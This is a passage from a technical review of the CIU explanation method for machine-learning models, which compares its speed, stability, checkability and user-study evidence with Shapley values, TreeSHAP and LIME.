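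The speed gap between CI and Shapley values is widest for the two functions, which have only four features, while the Adult data has 12. The number of feature subsets therefore does not explain the gap, which grows with the number of rows. A likely reason is that iml also reports the average prediction over the data. If the software recalculated that average for each explanation, it would need up to 194,481 extra predictions for the functions, on top of the 800 for the scores. On the Titanic data, which has the fewest rows, the ratio of 2.3 is close to the 2 expected from the number of model runs. So most of the 39-fold and 57-fold advantages probably come from the software rather than the methods. Främling also warns that the times depend on the implementation.

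The times presumably cover all 50 repetitions, since the Shapley calculations would otherwise have taken two months. If so, explaining the prediction for one person in the Adult data took 0.13 seconds with CI and 1 second with Shapley values. An applicant waiting for one explanation would hardly notice the difference, but an auditor explaining a million decisions would wait about a day and a half for CI and nearly 12 days for Shapley values.

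The more serious limitation is that Främling left out TreeSHAP, because he compared only methods that work for any model. The models for the non-linear function, the Titanic data and the Adult data were all tree ensembles, so TreeSHAP could have computed their Shapley values.

### Current speeds

Wettenstein and colleagues timed TreeSHAP and their faster version of it on models built with XGBoost, a gradient boosting library. For 1,000 people in the Adult data, TreeSHAP took 0.004 seconds with a model of 10 small trees and 7.8 seconds with one of 1,000 large trees. The new version took 0.002 and 1.3 seconds. For 1,000 clothing images of 784 pixels each and a model of 10,000 trees, it cut the time from 52 seconds to 5.6. CIU would need 78,400 model runs for each of those images if it treated every pixel as a feature.

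At these rates, the 25,000 Adult explanations in Främling's test would have taken TreeSHAP between 0.1 and 196 seconds, compared with 3,314 seconds for CI. The comparison is rough because the computers and models were different, and it is unfair to CIU, which would run faster in similarly optimised code. But for tree-based models, the 2023 timings no longer support a claim that CIU is faster than Shapley values in practice.

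The new version is now part of XGBoost's code. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a method that was even faster on graphics processors in 17 of 18 tests, typically by a factor of about five.

Other models still need sampling. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) choose each new pair of subsets based on what earlier results left most uncertain. Choosing takes time, so this helps only with slow models. At equal total time, their method was on average more accurate than the best methods with a fixed sampling plan when a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. At a tenth of a second per evaluation, CIU would take 100 seconds to explain a case with ten features if it ran the samples one at a time.

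One shortcut for estimating Shapley values is to train a tree model to imitate the black box and then apply TreeSHAP to the tree model. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), without a correction these estimates may never reach the true Shapley values, however many times one runs the black box.

### Fifty runs on the same case

Främling also explained the same cases 50 times with each method. For the linear function with all inputs at 0.5, CIU gave the same result every time. The Shapley and LIME scores varied so much that their signs changed at random. The pattern was similar for the other models, where CIU's variation was close to zero.

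CIU is this stable because its search always includes both ends of a feature's range, so the random samples make no difference when the output only rises or only falls across that range. In the non-linear function, some extremes lie between the ends, so the result can change slightly with the random samples.

A sampled Shapley value is an average over random draws, so it changes a little each time. In the linear function, x₁ has a weight of 0.4, and its values in the data have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 100 samples, the typical error of its score is therefore

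0.4 × 0.30 / √100 = 0.012.

The true score at x₁ = 0.5 is zero, so its estimate is as likely to be positive as negative. At x₁ = 0.9, the true score would be 0.16 and the typical error would still be 0.012, so the sign would almost never change between runs. Främling mostly chose near-average cases for these tests, where sign changes are most common.

LIME's explanations vary between runs because it draws new artificial instances each time. Främling and colleagues had already seen this with the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, where LIME gave his number of parents or children a negative score on some runs and a positive score on others.

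Främling gives credit assessments as an example of where such changes could be a major problem. If a bank explained the same refusal twice and a feature switched from helping the applicant to hurting them, the applicant would have good reason to distrust both explanations.

He also reports that global importance based on Shapley values varies a lot. For the linear function, he gives the share of x₁ as 0.40 ± 0.05, but the variation should be only about 0.005, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The corresponding figure for the non-linear function is 0.006. Nearly all of the variation for the linear function comes from drawing a new set of 1,000 cases each time, and exact Shapley values would vary by about as much. CI doesn't vary for this function because a linear model gives every case the same CI.

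### Removing the variation

More samples make Shapley values steadier, but the error falls slowly. Reducing the typical error from 0.012 to 0.0012 takes 100 times as many samples, or 80,000 model runs for four features. RDocumentation's *shapr* describes another R package that can check for convergence as it adds samples, so users don't have to guess how many they need.

Exact methods remove the variation. Four features have only 16 subsets, so all of them can be evaluated, and a fixed set of background rows gives the same scores every time. Greenwell's package has exact options for linear models and two kinds of boosted trees. It also offers a calculation without random draws that averages a feature's effect when it is the first to become known and its effect when it is the last. For the refused applicant's income, these effects are −0.20 and −0.30, so the average is −0.25. This calculation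 is exact for any model in which features interact only in pairs, as long as the background data stay the same.

The 2023 results show that CIU is more stable than sampled Shapley values at the same sample size, but they do not establish this for Shapley values in general.

### Stable results can be wrong

Fixing the random seed makes any of these methods repeatable, but no more accurate. Even without a fixed seed, CIU can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

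Suppose a model's output is 0.9 in one narrow interval covering 1% of a feature's range, away from the ends, and 0.1 everywhere else. The feature's true CI is 0.8. If the search uses 100 samples, consisting of the case itself, the two ends and 97 random values, the chance that all the random values miss the interval is 0.99⁹⁷, or about 38%. In those runs CIU gives a CI of 0.

| Share of the range with the high output | Missed with 100 samples | Missed with 1,000 samples |
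|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% |

Identical results from repeated runs don't prove that the search has found the extremes. With the 1% interval, repeating the calculation would soon reveal the problem, because CI would jump between 0 and 0.8. With the 0.01% interval, there is a 62% chance that all 50 runs would miss it, and CIU would then show zero variance while being completely wrong. However, real models may rarely have peaks this narrow, and an applicant may not care about a value that almost nobody has.

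Errors in sampled Shapley values are easier to detect and correct than errors in CI. They fall on both sides of the true value, so averaging several runs reduces them, and Greenwell's package can return the individual samples for calculating a margin of error. Missing an extreme output in a CIU search can only make CI too low, so taking the lowest and highest outputs from all runs gives a better estimate than averaging the CI values.

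For single features, evenly spaced values would be better than random ones. A grid of 101 values can't miss an interval that covers at least 1% of the range, and it gives the same result every time with about as much computation as random sampling.

For tree-based models, Främling suggests that software could probably find the extremes efficiently from the structure of the trees. This is fairly simple for a single feature, because the output can change only where a tree splits on that feature. The software would need to try just one value between each pair of neighbouring split points, plus one beyond each end. CI and CU would then be exact and repeatable for these models, as Shapley values already are with TreeSHAP.

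## Whether people can read and check a CIU explanation

Främling says one advantage of CIU is that it is "not a 'black box' in itself", because anyone can read CI and CU directly off an input-output plot. This matters because a refused applicant who can't check an explanation has to trust a second program to understand the bank's model.

### Reading the numbers off a plot

For the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, py-ciu printed a CI of 0.67 and a CU of 0.91 for age, with a predicted chance of survival of 0.61. A reader can check both numbers on the plot of predicted survival against age:

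1. Find the lowest and highest points of the curve. Going by the printed figures, these are about 0 and 0.67.
2. Divide the distance between them by the whole output range. For a probability this range is 1, so CI is 0.67.
3. Find the boy's own point, at age eight. Its height is 0.61, which is 0.61 / 0.67 = 0.91 of the way up, so CU is 0.91.

To guide the reader, the package can draw lines at the lowest and highest outputs, a red dot for the case and an orange line for the reference utility. If the dot is above the orange line, the contextual influence is positive. The reader only has to compare heights, subtract and divide.

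Checking a LIME coefficient takes much more work than checking a CIU value, because the reader needs all the artificial instances with their outputs and weights, and then has to fit the linear model again. No single output can confirm or refute the −0.47 that LIME gave the loan applicant for low income. Främling also complains that LIME's reference level is unclear. In the loan example it was 0.98, although the model gives a person with a high income and low debt only 0.80.

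With ten features, 512 subsets leave out income, so a reader checking income's Shapley value would need 512 differences between expected outputs. Each expected output is usually an average over many background rows. It is easier to check that the scores add up to the fixed total, but they can do so even if the individual scores are wrong.

A chart's scale can also mislead. When Främling explained a linear function with both inputs at 0.5, the Shapley estimates were 0.007 and −0.021, both sampling error around zero. The software stretched the axis to fit them, so the chart seemed to show one helpful feature and one harmful one. CI and CU have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, on which differences this small would hardly be visible.

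The plot can't show whether the search found the true extremes. If the software reports the age that gave 0.67, running the model once can confirm that output, but no single run can confirm that every other age gives a lower one. The plot also consists of a limited number of points, so if the plot and the search both miss a narrow peak, the curve will still match the CI.

### Two features, and more than two

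To check the CI of two features together, the reader must find the highest and lowest points on a surface. py-ciu can draw the surface, but Främling left out the guides, mainly because several planes in one picture might make it harder to read. One part of the surface may also hide another, and heights are hard to judge from an angle. For features with few values, a small table works better. Four numbers are enough to show what happens to the applicant with a high income and a guarantor if the high income, the guarantor or both are taken away.

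Groups of three or more features cannot be plotted this way. The concept "house condition" in the Ames model combines six columns of data, and readers who see its bar have to trust that the search tried the right combinations of values. So the claim of transparency holds for single features, with some difficulty for pairs, and not for larger groups. This matters because Främling uses groups to handle interactions and correlated features, where explanations of single features are least adequate.

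The software could show the two artificial houses that gave the lowest and highest prices. A reader could then run the model on them and judge whether such houses could exist. But this would not rule out another artificial house with a more extreme price.

### What CI and CU leave out

A rising and a falling curve can have the same CI and CU, as y = x and y = 1 − x did, and so can curves that differ in other ways. Suppose four banks use different models, and each model gives an applicant with savings of 50,000 euros a 0.50 probability of approval. In every model, the probability ranges from 0.20 to 0.80 as the savings vary between 0 and 100,000 euros. CI is therefore 0.6 and CU is 0.5 at all four banks.

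| Shape of the curve | Output with savings of 60,000 | Best amount of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.56 | 100,000 |
| Falls steadily | 0.44 | 0 |
| Jumps from 0.20 to 0.50 at 20,000 and to 0.80 at 90,000 | 0.50 | 90,000 or more |
| Rises to a peak at 60,000, then falls | 0.80 | 60,000 |

Saving another 10,000 euros would help a little at the first bank, hurt at the second, do nothing at the third and bring the best possible result at the fourth. The applicant can see this on the plot but not from CI and CU, so anyone who has the plot hardly needs the two numbers. They are useful mainly as a summary when there are too many plots to look at, but that is also when people are least likely to check them.

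Checking the score also doesn't show how the model works. A reader can confirm every number for the boy on the Titanic and still not know how the random forest predicts a better chance of survival for young children. The same curve could come from one simple rule about age or from hundreds of trees that each contribute a little. Främling's claim covers only the calculation of CI and CU, and it is fair for single features.

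### Does CIU have only one adjustable parameter?

Främling also writes that CIU has only one "tunable" parameter, the number of samples, and that this makes it robust and simple to use. But the results depend on several other choices:

- **The input limits and the output range.** As the capital gains example showed, one extreme value in the data can change both CI and CU.
- **The direction of utility.** Someone has to decide whether high outputs are good, and a seller and a buyer would disagree about house prices.
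- **The groups.** CIU explains whichever intermediate concepts the user defines.
- **The reference utility.** For the Boston data, Främling set it to 0.390, which corresponds to the average price. A feature with a CU of 0.45 then has a positive influence, while the default of 0.5 would make it negative.
- **The verbal thresholds.** py-ciu describes the boy's number of parents or children (CI 0.19, CU 0) as having "very low importance", and the R package's default label would be "not important". Yet the best value of this feature would raise his predicted chance of survival from 61% to 80%.

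The last two affect only the influence score and the wording, so they leave CI and CU unchanged. Taking more samples brings CI and CU closer to their exact values, whereas the other choices change those exact values or how people read them. For a classifier, a user who accepts the limits in the data and the default labels may never have to set anything else.

LIME and Shapley values also depend on choices of this kind, such as LIME's bins and the background data for Shapley values. CIU probably requires less of the user than either, but "one parameter" covers only what the user has to set, and the explanation depends on other choices too.

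### What users did with the explanations

In lecture slides from July 2023, Främling warns that an expert may not understand what an AI engineer understands, and that an end user is even less likely to. This applies to CIU too, since a loan applicant may misinterpret a number that is easy to read off a plot.

Cognitive science gives one reason to expect that people will find CIU natural, though only experiments can show whether they do. *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations* starts from the idea that people use mental representations to predict the results of their actions, and finds that CIU overlaps with recent theories of this kind.

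The most direct comparison is in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021), by Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, including Främling. They trained a neural network to detect bleeding in pictures from a capsule camera. It classified about 98.6% of the validation images correctly. They then recruited 60 people from a university setting, none chosen for medical knowledge, and assigned 20 each to LIME, SHAP and CIU. Most had a scientific or technical background, and about half had heard of explainable AI.

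After four practice images, the participants judged 16 images as bleeding or normal without any help. They then judged the same 16 images with explanations, which marked important areas but did not give the network's answer. Finally, they saw 12 more images, five with wrong explanations, and had to say which explanations were correct. The table shows averages, except for the row giving the number of people.

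| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments without explanations (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct judgments with explanations (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| People who said they understood the explanations (of 20) | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Minutes taken | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

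CIU has the best score in every row except time, where LIME was slightly faster. But most of the differences could be due to chance. No method significantly changed the number of correct judgments compared with no explanation (p = 0.738 for LIME, 0.464 for SHAP and 0.158 for CIU). With explanations, the CIU group did not do significantly better than the LIME group (p = 0.120) or the SHAP group (p = 0.073) on the usual two-tailed test. Nearly half of its lead over the LIME group existed before anyone saw an explanation.

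The task also left little room for improvement. People were right about 14 times out of 16 without help, and at least half of the CIU group got all 16 right with the explanations. Participants always saw the images without explanations first, so any improvement could partly come from seeing the same images twice. However, Knapič and colleagues compared the two rounds as if different people had taken part in each. A test that paired each person's two scores would probably have been more sensitive.

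The best evidence for CIU is the result on wrong explanations. Someone who called every explanation correct would score 7 out of 12, and the CIU group averaged 10.25. Its lead over the LIME group is significant (p = 0.018), while its lead over the SHAP group falls just short (p = 0.073). Part of the paper reports the LIME comparison as not significant (p = 0.120), but that figure is for the comparison of judgments about bleeding. Even p = 0.018 is not very strong evidence, because the team tested seven hypotheses and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.007.

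Knapič and colleagues conclude in their abstract that CIU "performed better than both LIME and SHAP" at supporting decisions and was more transparent to users. The first claim is stronger than the tests support. The experiment didn't really test the second, because nobody saw a CI or CU value or an input-output plot. The CIU group saw yellow outlines around parts of the picture, much like the LIME group. If CIU's outlines fitted the bleeding better, people could spot its wrong explanations more easily, even with no idea how the method works. Knapič and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that CIU marked the significant areas more accurately than LIME.

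The SHAP group's display was harder to read. It showed the evidence for both classes, in green and red, which may explain why these participants took about seven minutes longer. Their average score fell when they got explanations, but their median rose from 14 to 15, so a few people who did badly seem to have pulled the average down.

Satisfaction did not consistently predict performance. In the LIME group, the less satisfied people were, the more images they judged correctly. The SHAP group showed the opposite relationship, and the CIU group showed no significant relationship. Participants also asked for more precise outlines, explanations in words and a way to interact with the system.

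A second study used the idea of contextual importance without Främling as a co-author, although Sule Anjomshoae had worked with him on CIU's return in 2019. In *Context-based Image Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Anjomshoae, Omeiza and Jiang (2021) partly covered segments of a picture to see how much each one mattered to a model that classifies scenes. They showed general users a map of the important segments with either a written justification or a coloured bar graph of each segment's importance. In a study with 50 people, these explanations did better than existing methods based on gradients or on masking parts of the image.

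This result supports the use of contextual importance for pictures and suggests that words and bars may be worth adding. But the words and bars also make the cause of the advantage harder to identify, since heat maps from other methods usually have neither. Like the experiment on capsule images, the study tested how well people respond to marked areas of a picture. For tables of data, where CU can take any value between 0 and 1, Främling still described user studies as future work in 2024.

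Researchers have tested LIME and SHAP with more professionals than CIU. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers studies of systems that support clinical decisions. In one, physicians ranked the features they considered important for predicting sepsis before they saw LIME's explanations. 78% of the participants were satisfied, but inconsistencies in LIME limited their trust. Another study used surveys, focus groups and think-aloud sessions with 112 clinicians and developers to test a system that displays SHAP values. Knapič and colleagues acknowledge that physicians would be the most suitable people to test explanations of medical images.

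### Experts' expectations about homicide

The Brazilian study of homicide prediction compared CIU with experts' expectations, but it did not test whether the experts understood CIU. The model was a random forest that used the month and the counts of 34 types of crime in each neighbourhood to predict whether a homicide would occur there the following month. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues asked each of the six experts to pick and rank the ten most relevant of these 35 features, and deliberately did so before the experts had seen any explanation.

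CIU's ranking correlated significantly with those of two experts (p = 0.04 and 0.05), and Ribeiro Filho and colleagues call CIU the most suitable method for explaining this model. However, they compared six tools with six experts, and about two of those 36 comparisons would reach this significance level by chance. The two experts' rankings were also almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, so they hardly count as separate confirmations. Other experts disagreed sharply, with a correlation of −0.70 for one pair. The average over all pairs was only 0.04, so there was no common expert view for a method to match.

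The overall agreement is also only a little higher than chance would produce. The experts' lists contained 16 different features and the tools' top-ten lists contained 21. The 12 features in common are 48% of the 25 on either list and 75% of the experts' choices. But the tools' 21 features are 60% of all 35, so 21 features picked at random would include about 10 of the experts' 16.

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues used only CI because CI and CU gave equal rankings in their preliminary tests, the same reason as in the 2021 study of 41 data sets. But Främling's Titanic figures show that the two can rank features very differently, and two complete rankings of 35 features would be very unlikely to agree by chance. Ties could account for some of the agreement, because Ribeiro Filho and colleagues put features with equal scores in alphabetical order, but a misunderstanding of CU seems more likely.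 Their paper describes CU as a measure of how much smaller contexts in the data use a feature, which is not what Främling means by it.

CU, as Främling defines it, also makes little sense as a global ranking of importance. In his four-feature linear model, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, CU averages 0.5 over many cases for every feature, even though the weights range from 0.1 to 0.4.
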